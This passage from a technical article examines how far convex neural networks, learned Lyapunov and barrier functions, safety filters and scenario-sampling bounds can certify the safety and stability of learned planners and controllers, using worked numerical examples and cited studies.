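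If the changes have become very small and the plan meets the learned safety constraint in the original networks, the paper calls the plan certified. The constraint check establishes claim 2 because it uses the networks themselves. For claim 1, certification shows only that the first-order conditions for an optimum hold approximately, as they did at (1, 0) in the parking example. Converging to a plan that breaks the constraint suggests that there is no acceptable plan nearby, but it doesn't prove that none exists anywhere, which a dual certificate could do for a convex problem.

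The experiments compared successive convexification with two sampling planners, MPPI and CEM, which drew 128 times as many sequences per round so that all three used about the same computing time. An episode ended at the first violation. In the main comparison of 240 episodes per planner, successive convexification had a violation in 21% of episodes and each sampling planner in 25%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference from MPPI runs from 9.0 percentage points lower to 1.5 higher, so the advantage may be due to chance. Across all six learned models, the violation rate for successive convexification differed from those of the sampling planners by less than one percentage point.

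The starting plan mattered much more. Without the random sequences in step 1, 58% of episodes ended in a violation, as we would expect from a local method that can get stuck on the wrong side of an obstacle. With longer horizons, the method earned significantly more reward than the sampling planners given the same time, but there were too few violations to compare safety.

Certified plans were often unsafe in practice. On the easier of the two tasks, with no safety margin, the planner certified 97% of its plans, yet 57% of episodes ended in a violation. With a margin of 0.5 metres, it certified only 58% of its plans, but violations fell to 7% of episodes. A larger margin makes the learned problem harder to solve but leaves more room for error.

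Failing the learned constraint was still a useful warning of a violation. With a margin of at least 0.1 metres, a violation within the next ten steps was about 75 times as likely after a plan that failed the constraint as after one that met it. For each planner, 93% to 98% of violations followed such a warning. The sampling planners showed the same pattern, so the benefit comes from the learned constraint, not convexification. The robot had no fallback controller to take over after a warning.

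## Do convex Lyapunov and barrier functions keep a closed loop safe?

To show that the next planning problem will have a solution (claim 4) or that the system stays safe (claim 5), we must reason about the closed loop, the system and its controller running together indefinitely. Control engineers usually do this with a function of the state whose value can move in only one direction.

A Lyapunov function V is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and it falls along every trajectory, much as a swinging pendulum loses energy to friction. If V falls throughout a bounded sublevel set V(x) ≤ c, no trajectory that starts there can leave, because V would have to rise above c. Every such trajectory converges to the target, so the set is part of the region of attraction, which contains all starting states from which the system converges to the target. A barrier function h is at least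 zero on a safe set, and a limit on how fast h may fall keeps the system inside that set.

Networks can learn both kinds of function. Making them convex guarantees some of the required properties, but not that V falls.

### A bowl with a single bottom

Manek and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models*, build V from an ICNN g, with the target at 0:

V(x) = σ(g(x) − g(0)) + ε‖x‖².

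σ is a smoothed ReLU and ε is a small positive number. Both terms are zero at the target. Everywhere else the first is never negative and the second is positive, so V is positive except at the target, whatever the weights are. V is also convex because σ is convex and non-decreasing, so its only minimum is the target and its sublevel sets are convex.

Positivity doesn't depend on convexity, since the same formula works with an ordinary network in place of g. Convexity gives V its single minimum. This matters because, in continuous time, V changes at the rate ∇V(x)·ẋ, where ẋ is the velocity of the state. If the slope ∇V is zero anywhere other than the target, V can't fall there, whatever the controller does.

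Zhong, Ye and colleagues (2026) show in *PolarNet* how this can mislead training. The function V(x) = x² + sin²(πx) is positive away from 0 but has another minimum near 0.90. A controller trained to lower V can bring nearby states to 0.90 and hold them there. The usual training loss penalises only increases in V, so it can reach zero while the system is stuck. In a simulation designed to expose this problem, an existing method got stuck short of the target, but it succeeded with a network that can have only one minimum. Manek and Kolter's convex V already had a single minimum, although Zhong and colleagues believe their network is the first to guarantee one.

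Some systems also reach their target even though no convex V can prove it. Suppose a robot at (1, 0) has to back out to (2, 0) before it can drive around a wall to its target at (0, 0). To prove that the robot arrives, V would have to fall on the way from (1, 0) to (2, 0). But a convex V with V(0) = 0 must satisfy V(2x) ≥ 2V(x), because x is halfway between 0 and 2x, so V at least doubles between those points. Requiring only that V have a single minimum is much less restrictive. Zhong and colleagues show that for any stable target, a suitable V exists with no flat points except at the target, provided that the system's velocity doesn't change too abruptly with its state.

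### Changing a model until it is stable

Finding a V that falls along the trajectories of a given system is difficult. Manek and Kolter avoid the problem by learning the system too, and correcting it wherever V would not fall fast enough. Their model starts with an unrestricted network f̂ that predicts the velocity. The corrected velocity f has to satisfy ∇V·f ≤ −αV for a chosen rate α. For a fixed state, this is a half-space of permitted velocities, and the nearest one is

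f = f̂ − ∇V · ReLU(∇V·f̂ + αV)/‖∇V‖².

If V = x₁² + x₂² and α = 1, then at (1, 0) V is 1 and its gradient is (2, 0). If f̂ predicts a velocity of (1, 3) there, V would rise at a rate of 2. The correction subtracts (1.5, 0) and leaves the sideways motion unchanged. The velocity becomes (−0.5, 3), and V falls at a rate of exactly 1.

V needs a single minimum because the formula divides by its squared slope. At the target, the correction is 0/0, which *Learning Stabilizable Deep Dynamics Models* (2022) notes as a gap in the definition, so the programmer has to set the velocity there to zero. Everywhere else, V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt), even if both networks have random weights. In simulations of a damped pendulum with eight links, an ordinary network's error grew over time, while the stable model's error eventually shrank as both the real and the predicted pendulum came to rest.

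*Almost Surely Stable Deep Dynamics* (Lawrence, Forbes and colleagues, 2021) adapts the idea to discrete time steps. If V is too high at the predicted next state f̂(x), the model scales that state towards the target by the factor βV(x)/V(f̂(x)), where β is the fraction of V that may remain after the step. This lowers V enough when V is convex, because scaling a state by a factor γ below 1 then multiplies V by at most γ. The formula can move the state further than necessary. With V = x², β = 0.9, a current state of 1 and a prediction of 2, it returns 0.45, although 0.94 would have been close enough. For a non-convex V, the model finds the factor by bisection, which takes slightly more computation and gives the exact value. V must still rise along every ray from the target, so this version can't describe the robot that backs out either.

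These guarantees apply to the learned model, not the real system. Suppose the real system is ẋ = x, which moves away from 0, and f̂ has learned this perfectly. With V = x² and α = 1, the correction changes the model to ẋ = −0.5x. The corrected model is provably stable and predicts that the state will shrink, but the real state grows. Manek and Kolter say that they address a simpler problem than stabilising a known system. Min, Richards and Azizan (2023), in *Data-Driven Control with Inherent Lyapunov Stability*, learn a controller along with the model and V, but they also obtain stability by correcting the model.

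### Bending the bowl

Manek and Kolter recognise that convexity may be too strict, and offer a variant that first passes the state through an invertible function F:

V(x) = σ(g(F(x)) − g(F(0))) + ε‖x‖².

The sublevel sets of g(F(x)) can bend, which would suit the robot behind the wall. Manek and Kolter claim that this V has no other minimum and that the corrected dynamics are therefore always stable. The claim is false, because F bends the first term but not the second. Take ε = 0.1 and

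- F(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₂ − 3x₁(2 − x₁)), which is invertible,
- g(y₁, y₂) = 0.1y₁² + y₂², which is convex.

Without smoothing in σ, V is 0.8 at (2, 0) and at least 1.018 everywhere on the line x₁ = 1. Smoothing σ over the interval from 0 to 0.1 lowers both values by 0.05 and changes nothing else. Any path from (2, 0) to the target crosses that line, so V has another minimum on the side away from the target. At that minimum, the gradient of V is zero and the corrected velocity is undefined. Also applying F to the second term, making it ε‖F(x) − F(0)‖², removes the extra minimum if F is smooth and has a smooth inverse.

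A Polyak-Łojasiewicz network (PLNet) has this repaired form without the ICNN. Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester (2024), in *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Łojasiewicz Networks*, introduced it for learning costs, arguing that input convexity can be too strong a requirement. As a Lyapunov function it is

V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖²,

where G is a network that stretches every distance by a factor between μ and ν, both positive and chosen in advance. G is therefore invertible, V has one minimum, and

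½μ²‖x‖² ≤ V(x) ≤ ½ν²‖x‖².

As V falls, these bounds keep the state within ν/μ times its starting distance from the target. The sublevel sets can be non-convex.

*Learning Stable and Passive Neural Differential Equations* (Cheng, Wang and Manchester, 2024) used a PLNet to learn the motion of a damped double pendulum from 2,000 samples. The error of its simulated trajectories shrank to zero, while a model with an ICNN settled at a wrong resting position from some starting points. This is weaker evidence against convexity than it seems, because the ICNN model appears to leave out a step. Cheng and colleagues write that it is unclear how to make an ICNN zero at a known target, but Manek and Kolter do this by subtracting g(0).

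### Checking that V falls

If the dynamics are known or already learned, the engineer can't change them to suit V. In discrete time, with next state f(x), the remaining condition is

V(f(x)) − V(x) < 0 for every x in the region other than the target.

Even when f is linear and V is convex, this is one convex function minus another, so its largest value may lie anywhere in the region. Take the system x⁺ = −0.5x, which halves its distance from 0 at every step, and

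V(x) = max(−4x, x, 5x − 4).

V is convex, zero at 0 and positive elsewhere. On the interval from −2 to 2, it falls by 7 from the left end and by 2 from the right end. But from x = 1 the system moves to −0.5, and V rises from 1 to 2. The system is stable and V has every property that an ICNN can guarantee, but V is not a Lyapunov function. The corner rule gives the wrong answer because it holds for convex functions but not for differences between them.

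Checking only the corners of a set can prove a weaker property, invariance, which means that a system that starts in the set never leaves it. If f is linear and the set is a polytope, a bounded convex region with flat sides and finitely many corners, the set is invariant whenever every corner moves to a point in the set. Any other state in the set is a weighted average of the corners, so it moves to the same weighted average of their destinations, which is also in the set. In the example, V(x) ≤ 6 describes the interval from −1.5 to 2. Its ends move to 0.75 and −1, so the interval is invariant even though V sometimes rises inside it. Invariance would be enough to keep a system within safety limits, but it doesn't show that the system reaches its target.

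For nonlinear dynamics the corner argument can fail. For example, the non-convex system x⁺ = 4x(1 − x²) moves both −1 and 1 to the target, 0, but it moves 0.5 to 1.5, outside the interval. The corners are still useful for a box on which every component of the next state is a convex function of the current state, as when an ICNN models the dynamics and the controller is linear. The highest value of each component is then at a corner, and a convex minimisation finds the lowest, so the engineer can compare both with the sides of the box.

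### Six kinds of V on two systems

Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, compared convex and non-convex choices of V directly. They used known equations for two simulated systems, an inverted pendulum and a vehicle following a circular path, each with two state variables and time steps of 0.05 seconds. For each system they trained a small ReLU network as the controller, together with one of six kinds of V:

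- a plain network, shifted so that V(0) = 0,
- a plain network made positive by a ReLU and a small multiple of |x₁| + |x₂|,
- an ICNN with the same ReLU and the same added term (ICNN-L1),
- an ICNN with a small multiple of ‖x‖² instead (ICNN-L2),
- a PLNet with μ = 0.5 and ν = 2,
- a quadratic function xᵀPx.

The neural versions of V had between 321 and 342 parameters. Training had three stages. First, the controller was trained to imitate a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the standard optimal controller for a linear system with quadratic costs. Next, V was trained to decrease under that controller. Finally, both networks were trained together on states where a search had found V increasing.

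The verifier then divided the training region into boxes. In each box, the tool α,β-CROWN bounded the dynamics between two affine functions, and a mixed-integer program computed an upper bound on V(f(x)) − V(x). A negative bound in every box proves that V decreases, whether or not V is convex. The verifier used the same on/off encoding of ReLUs for the ICNNs as for the other networks, so the check was still a nonconvex problem when V was convex. When a check failed, the counterexamples were used in further training. Each run had a 15-minute limit.

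The certified region is the largest sublevel set that fits inside the verified region. Ledesma Martin and Pauli measured its area. Then, without retraining, they verified successive rings around the training region until one failed, and measured the area again. The table gives means over five random seeds, with the standard deviation after ±. Areas are in the units of the two state variables.

| V | Pendulum | Pendulum, expanded | Path tracking | Path tracking, expanded |
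|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 40.1 ± 15.7 | 193.9 | 9.8 ± 3.6 | 16.0 |
| Plain network, made positive | 24.5 ± 23.6 | 112.5 | 7.4 ± 3.6 | 8.6 |
| ICNN-L1 | 50.4 ± 18.4 | 256.0 | 8.7 ± 3.0 | 13.0 |
| ICNN-L2 | 33.6 ± 21.7 | 211.5 | 9.3 ± 2.9 | 16.2 |
| PLNet | 132.3 ± 11.2 | 820.7 | 13.6 ± 0.9 | 24.2 |
| Quadratic | 60.5 ± 0.0 | 323.8 | 12.1 ± 0.0 | 55.8 |

ICNN-L2 certified the pendulum in four of five runs, and every other combination succeeded in all five. The failed run counts as an area of zero. Without it, the mean for ICNN-L2 would be 42.0.

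With five seeds and this much spread, the ICNNs were not clearly better or worse than the plain network on either system. The PLNet was clearly better on the pendulum, where it needed only one round of verification, while both ICNNs and the plain network averaged more than five.

The quadratic function is also convex, yet it had a larger mean area than both ICNNs on both systems, and the largest of all on the path-tracking task after expansion, so these results don't show that convexity was the handicap. The PLNet results suggest that the area partly reflects the shape of the sublevel sets. Ledesma Martin and Pauli varied ν with μ fixed at 0.5, using one seed per setting. On the pendulum, the certified area before expansion fell steadily from 261.8 with ν = 1 to 63.6 with ν = 16. If ν were equal to μ, V would be ½μ²‖x‖², a convex function with round sublevel sets, so the PLNets with the largest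 regions were the ones constrained to be closest to that function. A round sublevel set fills much of a square region before it touches the sides, while a long thin one touches them early.

The pendulum is also easy to control. Its motor can produce about eight times the torque that gravity exerts, so it can hold the pendulum at any angle.

For all six kinds of V, "certified" means only that the system gets close to its target and, under some further conditions, stays close. Near the target, V falls by less and less and rounding errors make the check unreliable, so the verifier skips a small neighbourhood there. The theorem that turns a sublevel set into a region of attraction assumes that V falls everywhere except at the target itself, including in the skipped neighbourhood. Ledesma Martin and Pauli say that the computation therefore doesn't establish convergence to the target. Staying close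 is enough for most safety limits, since states near the target are usually safe, but the guarantee applies to the equations and not to a physical pendulum.

### Filtering actions with a barrier function

A barrier function can protect a system whose main controller has no safety guarantee. A safety filter based on the barrier function replaces the controller's proposed action u₀, if necessary, with the nearest action that keeps the system safe.

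Many machines are control-affine, which means that their velocity has the form

ẋ = a(x) + b(x)u.

The function a describes how the system drifts on its own, and b describes the effect of the action u. The filter requires h to fall no faster than a fixed rate κ times its own value:

∇h(x)·a(x) + ∇h(x)·b(x)u ≥ −κh(x).

The constraint stops h from decreasing once it reaches zero, so the system can't cross the boundary. When the filter computes u, the state x is known, so h(x), ∇h(x), a(x) and b(x) are fixed numbers and the constraint is linear in u. Minimising ‖u − u₀‖² under this constraint is therefore a convex problem for any differentiable h, whether or not it is convex in x, including a network with no sign restrictions.

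Suppose a robot sets its velocity directly and must avoid a round obstacle of radius 1 at the origin. The safe set is not convex, and the barrier function is h(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 1. At (1.5, 0), h is 1.25 and its gradient is (3, 0), so with κ = 1 the barrier condition is 3u₁ ≥ −1.25. If the controller proposes (−1, 0), the filter returns about (−0.42, 0). If the controller always proposes moving straight towards a target at (−2, 0), the robot slows down and comes to rest against the obstacle at (1, 0). It stays safe but never reaches the target, even though each action is the global optimum of its own optimization problem.

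The harder requirement is that a suitable action exists at every safe state. Consider a car d metres from a wall, moving towards it at speed v, with brakes that can slow it by at most 1 m/s². If h = d, then h falls at the rate v whatever the brakes do, so the filter has nothing to adjust. A better choice subtracts the stopping distance:

h = d − v²/2.

At d = 2 and v = 3, this h is −2.5, which is correctly negative because the car can no longer stop in time. With braking u, h changes at the rate v(u − 1), so full braking always stops it from falling. Proving that a learned h has this property requires searching over all safe states, much like checking that V falls.

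In this example −h = v²/2 − d is convex, so an ICNN could learn it, and the convexity has a practical benefit. A digital controller acts at intervals, so its filter should constrain the next sampled state instead of the current rate of change. With c = −h, and a and b now describing one time step, the condition becomes

c(a(x) + b(x)u) ≤ (1 − κ)c(x), with κ between 0 and 1.

The right-hand side is a number and the left-hand side is c applied to an affine function of u, so the constraint on the action is convex if c is convex. The constraint is generally not convex when c describes an obstacle.

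Running the continuous-time filter at intervals reverses the advantage. Suppose the robot has to stay *inside* the circle of radius 1 and is at (1, 0). The filter allows it to move along the tangent at a speed of 1, and after 0.1 seconds it is at (1, 0.1), slightly outside the circle. If the circle is an obstacle, the same movement is safe because it leads away from the circle.

A convex c can't describe a safe set that surrounds an obstacle, and dropping convexity doesn't fully solve the problem of getting past one. Cheng and colleagues note that the sublevel sets of a Lyapunov function V can always be deformed into a ball. A ball has no hole for an obstacle, so no V can certify, for every starting point around the obstacle, that a robot will avoid it and reach its goal.

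Binny, Anand and colleagues (2025) allow non-convex functions for this kind of task in *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning*. They train three unrestricted networks together, one for each of the robot's motion, V and a barrier function, using handwriting data and movements that people demonstrated on a robot arm. They then test the conditions at randomly drawn states, which gives a statistical bound on how often another random state would violate them. This method handles obstacles that a convex function would exclude, but, like the sampled collision checks described earlier, it gives no guarantee for the particular path the robot takes.

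### Learned cost-to-go in a planner

Convexity is better justified for the terminal cost in MPC. A planner with a short horizon can miss high costs just beyond it, so engineers add a terminal cost that estimates the cost-to-go, the lowest total cost of everything that happens afterwards. If the dynamics are linear and the costs and constraints are convex, the true cost-to-go is convex in the state. This is because averaging the best plans from two states gives a permitted plan from the state halfway between them, with a cost no higher than the average of their costs. An ICNN therefore matches the shape of the function it has to learn. With nonlinear dynamics, the averaged inputs may not produce the averaged trajectory, so the argument fails.

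The usual stability condition for a terminal cost F also requires a terminal set in which every state has a permitted action that keeps the next state in the set and lowers F by at least the cost of that step. The planner can then extend the rest of its old plan by one step, as in Badalamenti and colleagues' proof for tubes, so the next problem has a solution (claim 4). The extended plan costs less than the old one by at least the cost of the step just taken, so the optimal cost is a Lyapunov function. Both conclusions assume that the planner's model is exact. A convex F doesn't automatically satisfy the stability condition, and checking the condition also involves one convex function minus another.

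An error bound on the learned function gives a partial substitute. Suppose a planner looks one step ahead, its learned cost-to-go is within e of the true one at every state it can reach, and a permitted action always exists. The planner's chosen action is at least as good under the learned cost-to-go as the truly optimal action, so the learned cost-to-go falls at each step by at least the cost of that step minus 2e. If a step costs x² and e = 0.005, the learned cost-to-go falls whenever the state is more than 0.1 from the target, but the bound doesn't guarantee a decrease closer than that. The calculation works for any function with this accuracy, convex or not.

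An ICNN made of ReLUs can be flat near the target, which would give the planner no reason to prefer one state there to another. In *Learning a convex cost-to-go for single step model predictive control*, Turan, Mdoe and Jäschke (2023) therefore add xᵀPx, the cost-to-go of the LQR, which ignores all limits, to the ICNN's output. They prove that, under their assumptions, xᵀPx never exceeds the true cost-to-go, so the ICNN only has to learn a non-negative remainder. Where no limit is active, xᵀPx and the true cost-to-go differ by a constant, which doesn't affect which action is best. A second ICNN learns a penalty for states from which the original problem would have no solution.

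Their first test was a simulated bioreactor with two states. The one-step planner solved its version about a thousand times faster than the full problem, which considered 1,024 disturbance scenarios. From a start near the limits, a one-step planner with only the LQR term failed to reach the target within 60 steps. With the ICNNs, the system reached it but broke a limit for one step, because the networks were least accurate near the edge of the feasible region. The simulation used the same equations as the planner, so the learned penalty didn't guarantee claim 4 or claim 5 even with a perfect model. Turan and colleagues don't prove that the closed loop is stable.

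Convexity helped more clearly in the second test, a chemical reactor with four states. An ICNN trained on 50 examples led to fairly accurate control actions, with little variation between training runs. An ordinary network trained on the same number of examples varied much more, and both performed well with 400. Each example requires solving a full planning problem, so needing fewer examples matters for large systems.

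In *Convex Neural Network-Based Cost Modifications for Learning Model Predictive Control*, Seel, Kordabad and colleagues (2022) instead compensate for an inaccurate model by using reinforcement learning to adjust a convex network in the planner's cost while the system runs. They state that this choice of cost ensures nominal stability, meaning the closed loop is stable if the real system behaves exactly as the planner's model predicts.

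## What carries a guarantee from the learned model to the real system?

Nominal stability applies only to a system that behaves exactly as the planner's model predicts, and no real system does. Most of the certificates so far have the same limitation. To extend a guarantee from the learned constraint to the true one (claim 3), an engineer needs information about the real system that isn't in the network's weights, such as a limit on how fast the true constraint changes, the shape of the true safe set, or a random sample of the conditions the system will face.

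### Why the best plan is a risky one

In a convex problem, a safety constraint either makes no difference or puts the optimal plan exactly on the learned boundary, where ĉ = 0. If the optimal plan had ĉ < 0, every nearby plan would also meet the constraint, so the plan would be a local minimum of the problem without it. In a convex problem a local minimum is global, so dropping the constraint wouldn't lower the objective.

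When a plan's predicted value is exactly at an upper limit, any underestimate by the model makes the plan unsafe. On a hot afternoon, the bedroom cooling schedule that uses the least energy keeps the forecast temperature at the 25 °C limit, because cooling the room further would use more energy. If the forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low, the room ends up above 25 °C about half the time. If the forecast is at the limit for five steps and the errors are independent, the chance that the room stays within the limit at every step is 1 in 32.

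Selecting among many plans also makes an unsafe choice more likely. Suppose the hundred plans with the best objective values all break the true limit slightly, with c = 0.1, and the model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. Each plan has a 16% chance of looking safe. The chance that none of them does is about 3 in 100 million, so the planner will almost certainly choose an unsafe plan. A network's errors on similar plans are strongly correlated, so the real effect is usually smaller. But a planner that finds the global optimum is the least likely to miss a plan that scores well and looks safe only because of a model error.

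### A margin from samples and slopes

The usual remedy is to keep the plan some distance inside the learned boundary. To choose the distance, suppose an engineer has measured the true constraint c at a set of sample points and can assume the following:

- At every sample, ĉ differs from c by at most 0.02.
- Moving x by a distance r changes c by at most 2r and ĉ by at most 3r, so their Lipschitz constants are 2 and 3.
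- Every x that the planner can choose lies within 0.01 of a sample. This distance is the covering radius.

Let s be the sample nearest to x. The difference between c(x) and ĉ(x) is at most the sum of three differences, between c(x) and c(s), between c(s) and ĉ(s), and between ĉ(s) and ĉ(x):

|c(x) − ĉ(x)| ≤ 2 × 0.01 + 0.02 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.07.

A planner that requires ĉ(x) ≤ −0.07 therefore ensures c(x) ≤ 0. If ĉ is convex, so is ĉ + 0.07, and the planning problem stays convex. But the derivation doesn't use convexity, so the same margin works for any network with these constants.

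The engineer can compute an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant from its weights, even where the exact value is hard to compute. The true constraint's constant has to be assumed, because no finite set of measurements can prove that it is at most 2. Measurements can still prove that it is larger. For example, if measurements at two points 0.01 apart differ by 0.05, the constant is at least 5. Measurement error also adds to the margin, which has to be 0.08 if the instrument can be off by 0.01.

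This method is impractical with many inputs because keeping the covering radius small takes too many samples. If distance is the largest change in any one input and x ranges over the unit cube, a covering radius of 0.01 means that each sample covers a cube with sides of 0.02. A grid then needs 50 samples along each axis, which is 2,500 in two dimensions and 50⁶, or about 16 billion, in six. With a million samples in six dimensions, the grid has only ten per axis, so the covering radius is 0.05 and the margin grows to 0.27, which may leave no acceptable plans.

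The planner could instead stay within 0.01 of an existing sample, so the samples wouldn't need to cover the cube. But the permitted set would then be a union of small boxes, which generally isn't convex.

### Averages of safe points

If the true safe set is convex, far fewer samples are enough. Safe measurements at the 64 corners of the six-dimensional unit cube would prove that the whole cube is safe, because every point in it is a weighted average of the corners.

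The same holds for any collection of points known to be safe. All their weighted averages form their convex hull, and if the true safe set is convex, it contains this hull. For example, if (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) are safe, then so is (1, 1), because

(1, 1) = ½(0, 0) + ¼(4, 0) + ¼(0, 4).

The weights are a certificate that anyone can check with a few multiplications. A planner can also treat them as decision variables and minimise a convex cost over the hull, with no network in the constraint.

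The hull is also the largest region that can be proved safe from the safe points under this assumption. It is itself a convex set that contains them all, so the true safe set might be exactly the hull. A network that classes a point outside the hull as safe is extrapolating, even if the network is convex. Unsafe measurements can be used to prove that other points are unsafe. If 0 and 2 are safe and 3 is unsafe, everything from 0 to 2 is safe, and everything from 3 upwards is unsafe, since a safe point at 4 would make 3 safe too. The data don't determine which points between 2 and 3 are safe, so a network's classification there is a guess.

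The convex hull of ordinary operating data can be small when there are many dimensions. For example, a random point in the six-dimensional unit cube falls within 0.1 of a given corner along every axis only about once in a million draws. "Safe" also has to mean safe under every disturbance that matters, which a measurement taken without a failure doesn't establish.

### Testing whether the safe set is convex

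One unsafe point between two safe ones disproves the assumption, as the post on the track did. An engineer can look for such points by testing the midpoints of random pairs of safe points. It is better to run these tests in a simulator, because a failed test on the real system means entering an unsafe state.

The calculation for sampled collision checks also applies here. If more than 5% of such midpoints were unsafe, the chance of 270 independent tests all passing would be less than one in a million. So 270 passes are good evidence that unsafe midpoints are uncommon, though the tests could easily miss a thin obstacle. A convex network's low average error is even weaker evidence.

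Equations, where available, give much stronger support. With linear dynamics and convex limits on states and controls, the set of safe plans is convex, by the same averaging argument as for the cost-to-go. For a robot moving among obstacles, the equations usually imply that this set is not convex.

### Sampling the constraints

The covering argument needs so many samples because its conclusion holds at every point. In *Uncertain convex programs* (2005), Calafiore and Campi proposed accepting a small probability of violation instead. They applied the idea to control in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design* (2006).

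Let δ stand for the conditions that nobody controls, such as the sunshine over the next seven hours. The planner draws N independent samples of δ, called scenarios, and solves:

- minimise the cost J(x),
- subject to c(x, δᵢ) ≤ 0 for each of the N scenarios.

The probability that a new δ breaks the resulting plan depends on how many scenarios influenced the plan. A support constraint is one whose removal changes the solution. A convex problem with d decision variables has at most d support constraints. *Stable and Robust LQR Design via Scenario Approach* (2020) traces this limit to Helly's theorem, a result about intersections of convex sets. In *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, Campi and Garatti give the example of drawing the smallest disc around a cloud of points. The disc has three variables, two for its centre and one for its radius, so at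 most three points determine it, however many points the cloud contains.

If one extra scenario is drawn, the plan computed from the other N can violate it only if it is a support constraint of the problem with all N + 1. At most d of the N + 1 scenarios are support constraints, and the extra one is no more likely than any other to be among them. The probability of violation, averaged over possible data sets, is therefore at most d/(N + 1).

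An unlucky data set can do worse than the average. Campi and Garatti prove that the chance of getting a plan whose violation probability exceeds ε is at most

Σ (N choose i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to d − 1.

This is the chance that a coin which lands heads with probability ε does so fewer than d times in N tosses. Campi and Garatti also show that no smaller bound holds for all convex problems. To keep this chance at or below β, it is enough to use the simpler condition that Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The Scenario Approach for Systems and Control Design*, give:

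N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d).

For a plan with d = 5 variables, a permitted violation probability of ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶, the formula (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d) gives 753 scenarios. Using the exact sum reduces this to 459. If the engineer had fixed the plan before seeing any data, 270 successful tests would have been enough. The other 189 are needed because the same data are used to choose the plan and to certify it. With 753 scenarios, the average violation probability is at most 5/754, or 0.7%.

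Cutting β a millionfold, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹², raises the simple bound only from 753 to 1,306 scenarios, whereas halving ε doubles it. The bound doesn't depend on the number of uncertain quantities, so a detailed weather record needs no more scenarios than a single temperature. Campi and colleagues stress that convexity is the only structure the theorem requires. In one of their examples, 5,206 sampled versions of a system with imprecisely known parameters are enough to tune a noise compensator with ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰.

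A partially input-convex network with δ as its context fits this framework well. The linear-programming form adds hidden variables for each scenario, but they don't count towards d, because the set of plans each scenario allows is convex in the original five variables. With a ReLU network, the problem can have several optimal plans, but the theorem assumes there is only one. Campi and Garatti break ties by choosing the optimal plan closest to the origin.

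Used this way, the theorem bounds the chance that new weather makes ĉ positive. It doesn't bound the network's own error, because that would require computing the true constraint c(x, δᵢ) for a plan that nobody has tried. The engineer still needs a margin for that error, such as ĉ(x, δᵢ) ≤ −0.07.

The probability also applies to each plan separately. A planner that plans every 20 minutes makes 72 plans a day, so a 5% risk per plan allows an average of up to 3.6 plans with violations a day. If the risks of the individual plans are added up, keeping the chance of any violation in a day below 5% requires an ε of 0.05/72, which raises the simple bound to about 54,000 scenarios.

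### Problems that aren't convex

Without convexity, the cap of d support constraints no longer holds, and every scenario can be a support constraint even with a single decision variable. Suppose a car has to choose the nearest free parking space, and one space is taken in each scenario. If N scenarios together block the first N spaces, the car takes space N + 1. Removing any one scenario would free a nearer space, so all N are support constraints.

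A guarantee is still possible, but only after solving the problem. The planner finds the smallest group of scenarios that would have produced the same plan by itself. The size of this group is the plan's complexity, k. Wooding, Garatti and colleagues (2026), in *Scen-Opt*, which introduces a software toolbox for scenario problems, state the resulting bound, which also covers non-convex problems. The violation probability is at most 1 − t, except with probability β, where t is the solution between 0 and 1 of

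(β/N) Σ (m choose k) tᵐ⁻ᵏ = (N choose k) tᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from m = k to N − 1.

With 753 scenarios and β = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 3.8% for a complexity of 5 and 13% for a complexity of 50. If all 753 scenarios affect the solution, the bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing. A convex problem with five variables has a complexity of at most 5, so an engineer can choose the number of scenarios, N, in advance. A non-convex problem may have an equally low complexity, but the engineer learns this only after solving it.

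Finding the complexity can also be hard, as Gallo, Zoggia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robustness certificates in data-driven non-convex optimization with additively-uncertain constraints*. In a non-convex problem, removing a scenario can change the solution even if its constraint has slack there, so the planner may have to remove scenarios one at a time and solve the problem again each time.

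Gallo and colleagues avoid this when the uncertainty only shifts the limits, so that each constraint has the form g(x) ≤ b(δ). For each limit, only the scenario with the smallest b matters, because a plan that satisfies it also satisfies the others. With five limits, at most five scenarios matter, whatever the shape of g. The required number of scenarios for ε = 0.05 and β = 10⁻⁶ is again 459, as for a convex problem with five variables. The bound covers every plan that meets the sampled constraints, including one from a search that stopped early. Gallo and colleagues tested this on the problem of choosing which power stations to run, using real Spanish demand data, and found the bounds only slightly more cautious than those of the general method.

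This weakens the case for requiring convexity. A non-convex network gets the same guarantee in advance if its forecast error doesn't depend on the plan, because the error then only shifts the limit. This reasoning doesn't apply when the error depends on the plan, as it will for a network that extrapolates.

### When the samples don't describe the future

All these bounds assume that the scenarios are independent and come from the same distribution as the conditions the system will meet. Samples from a time series are often not independent. A month of hourly weather records has about 750 readings, but if the weather is nearly constant within each day, those readings contain little more information than 31 independent samples. With five variables and β = 10⁻⁶, the exact formula gives an ε of 56% for 31 samples, compared with less than 5% for 750.

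Feedback creates the same problem, because a controller's action depends on earlier errors and affects later ones. In *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn (2026) address this for a planner that forecasts directly from recorded trajectories. They run the controller, record the differences between its one-step forecasts and the measurements, and build scenarios from them. They assume that errors more than M steps apart are independent, so they keep only every (M + 1)th error.

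Their theorem bounds the chance that a new draw *from the stored errors* breaks the limits. These draws are independent even if the stored errors aren't, so the spacing matters only for whether the stored errors represent future ones, which the theorem doesn't cover. The method also draws a separate one-step error for each step of the horizon, whereas real forecast errors tend to grow with the horizon and persist from one step to the next. Still, the planner broke the limits much less often than the same planner without scenarios on a linear model of a Boeing 747 and a simulated pair of water tanks.

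The distribution of errors can also change after the engineer has collected the data. If no set of conditions is more than five times as likely in operation as it was in the data, the violation probability is at most five times as high, so a limit of 5% becomes 25%. This bound doesn't limit the effect of conditions that never occurred in the data. Zieglmeier and colleagues offer a version of their planner that keeps replacing old errors with new ones, which should help. But they acknowledge that their theorem no longer applies to this version, because it assumes that the distribution of errors stays the same.

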